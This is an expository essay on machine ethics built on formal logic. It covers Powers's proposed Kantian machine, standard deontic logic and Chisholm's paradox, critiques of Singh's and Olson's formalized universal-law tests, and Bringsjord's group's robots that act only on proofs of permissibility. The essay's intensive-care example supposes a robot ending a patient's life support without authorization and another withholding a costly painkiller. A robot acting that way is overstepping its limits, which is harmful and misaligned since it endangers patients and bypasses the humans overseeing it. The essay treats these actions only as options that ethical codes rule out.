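# Machine ethics by formal logic: Powers's Kantian machine and Bringsjord's provably ethical robots

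## Duties, maxims and the logic of "ought"

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It concerns what the machines themselves do, unlike the older field of computer ethics, which concerns how people use them. Machine ethics took shape in the mid-2000s, and two of its early papers proposed using formal logic, in which sentences are written in an exact notation and derived from one another by fixed rules. Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, asked whether a computer could run Immanuel Kant's test of right action. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, proposed robots that act only when a proof shows that the action is permissible.

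Powers and the Rensselaer group first presented their ideas at a symposium on machine ethics held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in autumn 2005. The AAAI (2005) list of papers includes Powers's "Deontological Machine Ethics" and the Rensselaer group's "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", along with a paper on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. Fuller versions appeared in the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), which was reprinted in a 2011 book on machine ethics, and Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello's *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). "Logicist" is Bringsjord's word for building artificial intelligence on explicit statements and formal proof.

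In the same issue, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) introduced engineers to the subject with an overview, *Why Machine Ethics?*. They expected philosophers to favor a "top-down" approach, encoding a particular moral theory in software and using it to rank the machine's options. In the alternative, "bottom-up" approach, the machine acquires its morals by learning or development. They were not very hopeful about the top-down approach. The principles that philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or fail to recommend any, and some look impossible to compute because the consequences of an action never end. This last problem is most serious for theories that require an agent to add up consequences. Powers and the Rensselaer group both worked with duties instead.

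### Duties and maxims

Duty-based, or deontological, ethics judges an action by whether it keeps to certain principles. Its usual rival is consequentialism, which in its simple forms picks the action with the highest total benefit to everyone it affects. A consequentialist tempted to lie to a customer would estimate the good and harm the lie would do, while a deontologist would ask whether there is a duty not to lie and might consider nothing else. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, draw the contrast by describing deontology as reasoning from inviolable principles to verdicts such as "obligatory" and "permissible". *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* opens with a similar contrast between the utilitarian's arithmetic and the "computational structure for judgment" that rules provide. A program can check a rule against a case without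 predicting the action's consequences, although to apply a rule against lying it still needs to know whether a statement is a lie.

Kant's account of where duties come from, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), starts with the maxim, the principle an agent acts on. A maxim states an action and its purpose, and on some accounts the circumstances too. Two people can do the same thing on different maxims. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may be acting on "I will give correct change in order to keep my customers", or on "I will give correct change in order to pay people what I owe them", and an observer at the counter would see no difference.

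Kant's formula of universal law requires an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can at the same time will as a universal law. The agent imagines everyone acting on that principle and asks whether one could consistently want this while acting on it oneself. The formula interested Powers because it provides a procedure for producing duties rather than a list of them. Powers (2005) suggested in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a machine could sort prospective actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency.

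A machine may not have maxims at all. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, grants that AI systems lack practical judgment, but argues that transformer models, the kind of network behind current chatbots, have a functionally equivalent mechanism that lets them form maxims. A designer can also write the maxim as a formula and give it to the program.

### Proofs, provers and exceptions

A proof starts from premises, and each later line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Bringsjord and colleagues give a simple example. The first premise is that Mary loves Tom, and the second is that for any x and y, if x loves y, then y loves x. Substituting Mary for x and Tom for y in the second premise gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". Together with the first premise, this implies that Tom loves Mary. The second premise is doubtful, but the proof is still valid, because a proof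 guarantees only that the conclusion is true *if* the premises are.

Logicians write Φ ⊢ P to mean that formula P is provable from the set of premises Φ. A theorem prover is a program that searches for such a proof or checks an existing one. A counter-model, a situation in which all the premises hold and P does not, shows that no proof exists, and a model finder is a program that searches for one. The Rensselaer group used a prover called Vampire and a model finder called Paradox. No program can settle every question of provability in first-order logic, the standard language of "all" and "some", so either search may run forever without an answer.

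Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In everyday moral reasoning, a new fact can. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon ought to go, but that conclusion no longer holds if they pass a road accident on the way and nobody else is around to help. Nonmonotonic logics allow for this. In answer set programming, one of the languages researchers use for nonmonotonic reasoning, a rule can have the form "conclude H if A is true and B can safely be assumed false". If H is "keep the appointment", A is "you promised" and B is "there is an emergency", the program stops drawing H from this rule once somebody asserts B. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, treat it as generally accepted that ethical rules are defaults that allow exceptions, and recommend nonmonotonic logics for that reason.

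### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The simplest and most studied system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. "O p" reads "it ought to be that p". With ¬ for "not", the other notions follow by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out:

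- p is forbidden when O¬p: it ought to be that not p.
- p is permitted when ¬O¬p: it is not the case that it ought to be that not p.

So a permission is the absence of a duty to the contrary. SDL has three axioms and two rules. The arrow means "if … then".

| | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | every tautology | Anything true by its logical form alone, such as "p or not p", is an axiom. |
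| A2 | O(p → q) → (O p → O q) | If it ought to be that p brings q with it, then if p ought to be, q ought to be. |
| A3 | O p → ¬O¬p | If it ought to be that p, it is not the case that it ought to be that not p. |
| Rule 1 | from p and p → q, infer q | Given p, and given that if p then q, conclude q. (Modus ponens.) |
| Rule 2 | if p is a theorem, so is O p | Whatever logic alone can prove also ought to be. |

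The last rule applies only where p can be proved without premises about the world, so it does not allow a step from "p is true" to "p ought to be". Under this rule, logical truths count as obligatory, which is odd but mostly harmless. A3 rules out a clash between duties, and by the definition above it amounts to "whatever is obligatory is permitted".

The semantics behind SDL's axioms treats some possible worlds, or ways things might have gone, as morally acceptable. O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world. The actual world may not be one of them, because people break their obligations, so SDL has no axiom leading from O p to p.

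Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not represent agents, so "it ought to be that the patient gets the drug" does not specify who is responsible for this. SDL's arrow is the "if" of propositional logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. An arrow sentence with a false first part is therefore true, whatever its second part.

### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty about what to do once another duty has been broken. For example, if you have hurt your friend, you should apologize. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL cannot adequately represent such duties, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell the paradox with a surgeon named Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to". The first four lines below set out the example, and the rest are derived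 from them in SDL.

| Line | Formula | In English | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O s | It ought to be that Jones operates. | premise |
| 2 | O(s → t) | It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient so. | premise |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. | premise |
| 4 | ¬s | He does not operate. | premise |
| 5 | O s → O t | If he ought to operate, he ought to tell. | line 2 and A2 |
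| 6 | O t | He ought to tell. | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | He ought not to tell. | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | It is not the case that he ought not to tell. | line 6 and A3 |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, even though the story is ordinary. Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has happened in some hospital. In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, so a robot that used SDL and acted whenever it could prove an action permissible could prove any action permissible.

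Giving up A3 does not help much, because lines 6 and 7 would remain. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, one can still derive O r from them for any r, so everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden.

The clash comes from deriving an unconditional "ought" from a conditional one in two different ways. Line 6 derives a duty from another duty, which logicians call deontic detachment. He ought to operate, and operating ought to go with telling, so he ought to tell. Line 7 derives a duty from a fact, which they call factual detachment. He is not operating, so he ought not to tell. SDL permits both here because line 2 puts the O outside the "if" sentence and line 3 puts it inside.

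Writing lines 2 and 3 in the same form removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the four sentences redundant, whereas in the ordinary story each sentence adds information. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it already follows from line 1, and so does O(¬s → t), which gives the opposite advice. If line 2 instead becomes s → O t, it is automatically true because Jones does not operate and the "if" part is therefore false. The same is true of s → O¬t.

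The usual solution is an operator with two places. "O(t | s)" means "given s, it ought to be that t", and on one standard account it is true when t holds in all the best situations among those where s holds. In the best situation for Jones, he operates and tells. If he does not operate, keeping quiet is better than announcing an operation that will not happen. Now O s, O(t | s), O(¬t | ¬s) and ¬s are all true together. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) obtains the same result for Chisholm's original version, in which Jones should go and help his neighbors and should tell them he is coming. The contradiction does not arise because line 7 no longer follows. The fact that Jones does not operate does not change the ranking, and in the best situation overall he still operates and tells.

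This gives no usable instruction to the surgeon who is not going to operate, because the logic contains a duty for people in his position but no way to apply it to him. Many logicians therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. The conditional duty then becomes an actual one. Unrestricted detachment has worse results, as James Forrester's 1984 example shows. The example starts from a conditional duty: if a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, unrestricted detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her.

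Daniel Bonevac proposed another solution in 1998, a nonmonotonic "if" under which the duty drawn from the facts takes precedence over the duty drawn from the ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia article raises a good objection. An exception cancels a duty, but Jones still has his duty to operate and has broken it, and a logic for moral agents ought to distinguish the two cases. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) raises the same question, since it uses answer set programming to treat norms as constraints that other conditions can preempt. Logicians are still working on the problem, as *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) shows.

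Bringsjord and colleagues listed the paradox first among the difficulties facing their method, because even if robots never fail in their duties, the people they work with will. In 2006 they were still trying to adapt and mechanize logics that could handle the paradox. By 2018 Bringsjord's group had a calculus with a two-place "ought", which, according to Govindarajulu and colleagues, blocks the standard list of contradictions.

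### Where the duties come from

A machine can use deontic logic to work out what follows from its duties, but the logic is almost no help in finding them. The two proposals differ on where the duties come from. Powers wants the machine to derive them from a single principle, the formula of universal law, and he considers three ways this derivation might work. If it did work, nobody would have to write "do not lie" into the program, because the maxim of lying would fail the universal law test.

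Bringsjord's group wants the machine to obey an ethical code that people have chosen. In their worked example, two robots care for patients in an intensive care unit, and human overseers choose the code from which the reasoning starts. The group expresses no preference among moral theories and lets overseers combine them, for example by using a utilitarian rule for painkiller dosage and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. The code could also be Kantian, and Powers's machine, if anyone could build it, might write it.

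## Can a machine run Kant's test of universal law?

Powers asked what a Kantian machine would have to compute, but he did not build one. He considered three answers. The test of universal law might check for "mere consistency", work like commonsense practical reasoning, or check whether a whole set of maxims is coherent.

### Three readings of the test

If the test only checks consistency, the machine starts from the facts and the assumption that everyone acts on a single maxim, then deduces what follows. If it derives a contradiction, the maxim is forbidden.

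Powers had already seen this problem in 2005. The test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. It would reject "I will keep this promise and also break it" but allow "Everyone who needs money makes a false promise", since a world full of liars is logically consistent. The contradiction Kant had in mind appears only when the machine also has information about how lenders treat liars. Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, which would produce more verdicts. But somebody has to write the buttressing rules, and the test was attractive because nobody would have to write the morals in by hand.

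The commonsense reading uses a nonmonotonic logic, and Powers's candidate was Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980. A default has the form "if A, and nothing known rules out B, conclude C". For example, if someone promises to repay a loan, and nothing known rules out repayment, the machine concludes that they will repay it. Given information that one person cheated, it can still conclude that others will repay. Defaults can also represent the conditions that defeat a maxim, such as the emergency that excuses a missed appointment.

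Powers listed nonmonotonic inference among the challenges for a Kantian machine. Before applying a default, the machine has to show that B cannot be disproved from what it knows. Defaults can also conflict. If the only way to keep a promise is to leave someone in danger, "keep promises" and "help people in danger" support incompatible conclusions. Reiter's logic allows either set of conclusions but provides no way to choose between them.

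On the coherence reading, the machine checks a new maxim against all the maxims it already holds. Powers compares this to belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. The usual aim is to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible. Dyoub and colleagues find it unclear how a machine would update its maxims this way. Belief revision requires ranking what to give up first, and ranking maxims would itself be a moral judgment, so the machine would need some ethics before it could revise its maxims.

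None of the three readings was implemented. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, noted that Powers gave no details of a formalization. They formalized a different Kantian principle, the rule against treating people merely as means.

### Singh's test in Isabelle

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized the universal law test using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and finds parts of them automatically.

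Anyone who writes the test as code has to decide what counts as a contradiction. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the action in a world where everyone acted on it. False promises fail because promising would no longer exist. But killing remains possible however many people do it, so a mother's maxim of killing her crying children to get some sleep would pass. Singh therefore follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who looks for a *practical* contradiction, where the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone acted that way. The mother's maxim fails this version because she has to be alive to sleep, and if all mothers killed crying children, her own mother might have killed her.

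Singh writes a maxim as (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do A for goal G", and defines four terms:

- A person s *wills* the maxim when C → A(s), so that s does A if the circumstances hold.
- The maxim is *effective* for s when G is true exactly if s wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* when it follows from everyone's willing it that it is not effective.
- The maxim is *well-formed* when C does not already contain A or G. A plan to eat breakfast whenever one is already eating it, for example, is not well-formed.

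Kant's test then becomes the axiom that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable. Singh added it to an existing Isabelle version of a deontic logic with a two-place "ought", in about 100 lines of code. A model finder called Nitpick showed that the axiom does not follow from the base logic and is consistent with it. Singh had not planned to require well-formed maxims, but found that the axiom was inconsistent without this condition.

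The main demonstration concerns lies and jokes. A liar says something false to achieve a goal that requires someone to believe it. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Universal lying therefore defeats the liar's goal, so lying is prohibited. A joker also says something false, but a joke can amuse people who do not believe it, so joking should be permissible.

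This is a sensible argument, but the definition of "well-formed" breaks the formal version. Singh writes it as ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) in every world. Because the arrow is the "if" of propositional logic, a maxim is well-formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, s does not act, and the goal goes unmet. But then s never wills the maxim, so there is no world in which everyone wills it, and "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is automatically true. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, however harmless.

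The printed proof about lying confirms this, since its steps cite the premise that the maxim is well-formed but never the premise that it is a lie or the premise about trust. The axiom also prohibits the joke, so Isabelle could have proved joking permissible only from contradictory assumptions.

The mistake is probably easy to fix. Singh seems to have wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances lead to the act or the goal in *every* world, which only requires moving the "not". The argument about lying then works on paper and uses the premise about trust as intended. Somebody would have to rerun the other results.

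One of these is the old puzzle about a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that you may lie, because the murderer is concealing the plan and you are only lying to a liar. Singh encoded three of her argument's assumptions about what the murderer believes, but Isabelle proved the lie permissible without using any of them, as noted in a comment in the code. So the proof is not evidence that Korsgaard's argument works.

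Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalization is faithful to Kant. They check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit both conventional acts, such as false promising, and natural ones, such as killing. Singh's system passed all eight, the base logic passed none, and a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Singh checked the system against the tests while developing it. Also, none of the tests requires the system to permit an innocent maxim, so a system that prohibits too much can still pass them all.

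### A proof about a false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also looks for practical contradictions, but derives them from rules about willing. Three of the rules matter here. Someone who wills a thing also wills whatever follows from it. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Someone who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose.

In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a false promise to repay. Olson's procedure universalizes a maxim by replacing its names with variables, so "Karli" becomes "everyone who wants travel money" and "Jan" becomes "somebody".

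In the table, which simplifies Olson's notation, k is Karli and j is Jan. P(x, y) means that x promises y to repay, F(x, y) that x makes that promise falsely, T(x) that x has travel money, and B(y) that y believes promises to repay. K stands for "Karli wills that". Lines 4, 5, 7 and 8 hold for every x and y.

| Line | Formula | In English | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For(F(k, j), T(k)) | Karli makes Jan a false promise in order to have travel money. | maxim |
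| 2 | ∀x (Wills(x, T(x)) → ∃y F(x, y)) | Everyone who wills to have travel money makes somebody a false promise. | universalized maxim |
| 3 | ∃x (x ≠ k ∧ Wills(x, T(x))) | Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money. | background fact 1 |
| 4 | Causes(P(x, y), T(x)) → B(y) | Promising gets you travel money only if the other person believes you. | background fact 2 |
| 5 | B(y) → ¬∃v∃w F(v, w) | People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. | background fact 3 |
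| 6 | K ∃x∃y F(x, y) | Karli wills that somebody makes a false promise. | lines 2 and 3 |
| 7 | K ¬B(y) | She wills that nobody believes promises to repay. | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | K ¬Causes(P(x, y), T(x)) | She wills that promising gets nobody travel money. | lines 4 and 7 |
| 9 | K ¬Causes(F(k, j), T(k)) | She wills that her false promise to Jan does not get her the money. | line 8, as a false promise is a promise |
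| 10 | K Causes(F(k, j), T(k)) | She wills that it does. | line 1 and the rule about purposes |

Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other, because nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Acting on the maxim is therefore impermissible.

Olson gives two more proofs. The first concerns murdering a rival candidate to get and keep a job. If everyone did this, somebody else who wanted Karli's job would soon murder her, so she would not keep it. The second concerns never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. Everyone needs some help to stay alive, and Karli has to be alive to will anything, so she cannot will that nobody helps. This contradiction does not depend on her goal of leisure. Kantians hold that the first kind of failure gives a strict duty never to do something, while the second gives a looser duty to help some people sometimes.

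### One broken promise

Line 5 is false, because people believe promises every day even though other people break theirs. As Olson acknowledges, Powers pointed out in 2006 that promising survives occasional breaches.

The falsehood also makes the universalized maxim in line 2 and the other traveler in line 3 unnecessary. Karli's maxim already includes one false promise, her own. Under line 5, that promise is enough to end all trust, so line 6 and everything after it follow from her maxim alone. Kant's test is supposed to catch people whose plans work only because others do not act the same way, but in this proof Karli's plan would fail even if no one else ever made a false promise.

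Karli's maxim of borrowing honestly leads to the same contradiction if the program's premises also include the fact that somebody has made a false promise to repay. Lines 4 and 5 then imply that nobody believes promises to repay and that nobody gets money by making them.

Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few", which would allow a more plausible line 5: people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are sincere. The argument would then use the universalized maxim, but it might still not lead to a contradiction.

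Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, divides Kant's argument into four steps: (1) if everyone acted on the maxim of false promising, there would be no good reason to trust promises; (2) everyone would know this; (3) so nobody would trust promises; (4) so promising would disappear. Sesardić rejects all four. Against the first, people who lie only when it benefits them would still keep many promises, and if 20% of promises were false, it would be reasonable to trust a random one. Against the second, no law of nature is known to everybody. Against the third, there would always be children and gullible adults. Emails from supposed African princes are notorious, yet one report put the losses from such scams at over $12 billion in 2013. Against the fourth, a lender who trusts nobody can still lend money and rely on the courts, or on threats, to get it back.

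Olson's version avoids part of the first objection, since its universalized maxim has everyone who wants travel money making a false promise, whether or not it benefits them. But they could still make honest promises too. The objection about gullible people is harder to avoid, because the step from line 6 to line 7 requires that *nobody* believe promises, and the most anyone can plausibly predict is that few people would.

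A defender of Kant could make a weaker argument. Korsgaard claims that promising does not work unless people generally promise in good faith, and one might say that Karli cannot rationally will that her method become unreliable. This is reasonable, but a theorem prover would find no contradiction, because "false promises rarely work" is consistent with "this false promise works". The program would need probabilities, and someone would have to decide how unreliable a method must become before the maxim fails.

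### Describing the maxim

The verdict also depends on the wording of the maxim. Singh gives the example of a man named John Doe who restricts his maxim of lying for easy money to people with his own name. The maxim passes the test because trust would survive if only John Does lied. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. The obvious reply is that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but then the machine needs a way to tell which circumstances are relevant.

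Bad wording can also make an innocent maxim fail. Critics of Kant have worried about a maxim that has any man marry another man to share his life with him. It seems to fail the test, because if all men did this, there would be no more children. Kantians answer that the correct maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. Singh agrees, and says that finding this wording requires knowing that people generally marry for love.

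Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims so that they can't be tailored to pass the test, but the description of the action can be tailored too. Karli's murder of Jan can truthfully be described as the destruction of a collection of cells, and under this description it might pass. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment. Users of the logic can then avoid listing forbidden actions, but they still need a good deal of moral sense to write its inputs.

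### Proving that something is allowed

In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the facts together with the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal version. A prover can show that a maxim is prohibited by finding one contradiction, but showing that it is permissible requires establishing that no contradiction exists. No program can always do this, because Olson's system includes first-order logic, though a model finder may succeed when the world in question is small and finite. All three of Olson's worked proofs end in prohibitions. For a permissible case, a surgeon cutting into a willing patient, Olson states without proof that no contradiction would arise. Singh's axiom cannot help, because it specifies only when a maxim is prohibited.

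Ordinary facts can also produce contradictions that have nothing to do with ethics. In Olson's proofs, if Karli wills one thing, she also wills anything that follows from it by an "if" sentence that is true in her world. Suppose the program records that she has no travel money, which is why she is considering the maxim. Then "if Karli has travel money, she does not have travel money" is true, because its first part is false. So if she wills to have the money, she also wills not to have it, and every way of getting it becomes impermissible, including earning it. Limiting the rule to general laws would probably solve this.

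### Does the machine have to be free?

Some philosophers think a Kantian machine is impossible however good the logic gets. In 2009 Ryan Tonkens objected that a machine built on Kant's ethics would have to be a full ethical agent, both rational and free, and a programmed machine does not seem to be free. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) makes a similar argument. Kant distinguished between acting *from* duty and merely conforming to it, like the shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep customers. Manna and Nath think a machine can only conform, because it follows its programming and cannot choose to do otherwise.

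Powers counts it as an advantage that a machine's output follows automatically from its conclusion, whereas humans often know what they ought to do and fail to do it. For Kant, however, "ought" applies only to beings who could act otherwise, so a holy will, which necessarily does what is right, is under no imperatives.

Powers asked only whether a machine could exhibit "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and he remarked that a great many humans may do no better. Sanwoolu thinks the objection from agency is too hasty, and argues that an AI system can be aligned with Kantian principles without being the kind of agent Kant had in mind.

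This reply is enough for most practical purposes. Someone who borrows money from a machine, or lends to one, mainly needs it to keep its promises and doesn't have to settle what its motives are. But freedom matters for deciding whom to blame. If the machine could not have done otherwise, the people who wrote its maxims and background facts are responsible for a wrong verdict. Manna and Nath likewise want humans to remain accountable for what such machines do.

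## Acting only on a proof of permission

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello leave the moral thinking to people from the start, so their robots never have to test a maxim.

### From an ethical code to a robot

The overseers first choose an ethical code. They can start from a general moral theory and add rules for the setting. For a hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues expect the code to classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. Philosophers would normally write the code in English, and somebody then has to translate it into formulas of a deontic logic.

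Translating a short rule into logic shows how much it can require. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord's group sketches a formula for it: for any robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not hold. Every robot then has a duty to prevent every injury to every human, including a surgeon's incision, unless somebody defines "injurious" to exclude it.

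The prover also needs premises with no moral content. Some are general truths, such as that if moment A is later than moment B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C. Others describe the place where the robot works, including the floor plan of the hospital. The robot may perform an action only if there is a proof from the code and these premises that the action is permissible.

When the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behavior and the overseers decide, using an interactive program to query theorem provers and model finders. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), a set of slides, Bringsjord says people have to help "because machines are such dim reasoners". People also have to be able to read the proofs. The group therefore prefers natural deduction, in which one supposes something and draws out the consequences, as mathematicians do.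 Many provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that almost no one can follow.

The proofs should establish two conditions:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, except where available actions tie or conflict.

Without the second condition, a robot could often comply by doing nothing.

### Why proof?

One of the three reasons Bringsjord and colleagues give for using logic is that ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason from them. Even utilitarians, who may need numbers to say how good an outcome is, end with a sentence about what somebody ought to do. This reason shows that logic can check a moral argument, but not that a robot should decide by logic. Another reason is logic's record in computer science, a field that grew out of logic.

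The third reason, trust, is the most important. Engineers can run software on many test cases and trust it if it does well, but it may pass every test and still fail the next time somebody uses it. A proof that the software will behave as expected leaves no such gap. Bringsjord's slides are blunter: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." (Enumerative induction is generalizing from a run of cases.)

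Proof has this advantage only for what follows from the premises. Some of a hospital robot's premises come from sensors and patient records, whose error rates can only be found by checking them against the world. A robot with a valid proof can still give a drug to the wrong patient if two wristbands were swapped.

### Seeing to it that

Standard deontic logic does not represent agents, so the group used a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) argues that "the agent ought to do this" differs in meaning from "it ought to be that the agent does this". Suppose a doctor can either leave a patient's mild illness alone or give an untested drug that will cure or kill the patient. In the best possible future, the doctor gives the drug and it works. In that sense it ought to be that the doctor gives the drug, but it hardly follows that the doctor ought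 to give it.

Horty's logic treats time as branching. Several futures are possible at any moment, and an agent's action rules some of them out, usually without settling on one. There are two operators, written here as "Does" and "Ought":

- Does(a, P), read "a sees to it that P", is true when P holds in every future that a's action leaves open.
- Ought(a, P), read "a ought to see to it that P", is true when P holds in every future left open by a's optimal actions.

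An action is optimal if no alternative dominates it. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and better in some cases. Neither of the doctor's options dominates the other, so there is no duty to give the drug. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which applies the logic to self-driving cars, also defines a stricter "sees to it", on which an agent does something only if it could have chosen not to.

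In 2004 Yuko Murakami supplied axioms for Horty's logic and showed that it is decidable, so a program can always settle whether a formula is a theorem. More recently, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) set out to provide automated procedures that also produce a certificate of the answer. ("STIT" stands for "sees to it that".)

### Two robots in intensive care

The group's worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls.

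Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can end H1's life support without authorization, so that her organs go to five people who will otherwise soon die. The formulas call this *term*. R2 can hold back H2's drug to save the hospital money, which they call *delay*. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | Duties |
|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to see to it that *term* happens. |
| J* | The duty in J, and R2 ought to see to it that *delay* happens. |
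| O | R2 ought to see to it that *delay* does not happen. |
| O* | The duty in O, and R1 ought to see to it that *term* does not happen. |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, while O is closer to common sense. The designers then rank what might happen, using symbols rather than numbers so as not to suggest that they are adding up utility:

| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug | +!! (best) |
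| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − (bad) |
| ends life support | gives the drug | −! (worse) |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! (worst) |

Because a duty to do something does not imply that anybody does it, the group also assumes that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it sees to it that P. The doubled "ought" makes no difference in Horty's logic. An agent's duties at a given moment do not depend on which future comes about, so any duty it has then holds in every open future, including those that follow optimal actions. The doubled "ought" therefore follows from the single one, and the assumption amounts to "the robots do whatever they ought to do".

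The query is whether the best outcome is provable from each code. For O* it is:

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O* | supposition that this code is in force |
| 2 | O* → Ought(R1, ¬term) | definition of O* |
| 3 | O* → O | definition of O* |
| 4 | O → Ought(R2, ¬delay) | definition of O |
| 5 | Ought(R1, ¬term) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Ought(R2, ¬delay) | lines 1, 3 and 4 |
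| 7 | Does(R1, ¬term) | line 5, as robots meet their obligations |
| 8 | Does(R2, ¬delay) | line 6, as robots meet their obligations |
| 9 | (Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay)) → (+!!) | ranking of outcomes |
| 10 | (+!!) | lines 7, 8 and 9 |

The other three codes get the answer "no". Under J, R1 ends the life support, and under J* the same kind of proof leads to the worst outcome. Nothing in code O is objectionable, and it guarantees that H2 gets the drug, but it doesn't oblige R1 either to maintain or to end H1's life support, so R1 might end it. The best outcome is still possible under O, so Bringsjord and colleagues should have written that it is guaranteed only under O*, not that it can be obtained only under O*.

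### What the proof covers

The result is that the best-ranked outcome happens if O* is in force, the robots do everything they ought to do, and the outcomes have the ranks the designers gave them.

The argument depends heavily on the middle condition. Bringsjord and colleagues remark that their formula for it has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the formula can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, where agents are free to choose worse actions than they ought to. Somebody has to establish separately that R1 does its duty, which depends on its software and motors.

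The ranking is a moral judgment too. The five people waiting for organs don't appear in any of the formulas. An overseer who counted lives might put the label "+!!" on the row where R1 ends life support and R2 saves money for other patients, and the prover would then certify J* just as easily.

The ranking already implies the code. The outcome ranks higher if R1 keeps the life support on, whatever R2 does, and it ranks higher if R2 gives the drug, whatever R1 does. If these ranks are the values in Horty's definition of "ought", both duties in O* follow without anyone writing them down. So the query shows only that two statements of the same moral view agree, which gives no reason to think that the view is right. The query is still useful, since it would alert a hospital that had adopted O and forgotten about R1.

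Nor is the method Kantian, although it deals in duties: the prover handled the utilitarian code J in the same way as O*.

The example also contains no proof that an action is permitted, though deriving one takes only one more step. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so under O* R1 may keep the life support on. But O* doesn't cover turning a patient over or opening a window, and the absence of a rule doesn't prove that these actions are permitted. Bringsjord and colleagues recognize this, and expect a real code to classify every basic action a hospital robot can perform. If the code fails to classify an action, the robot stops and waits for the overseers, which delays the drug if H2 needs it at that time.

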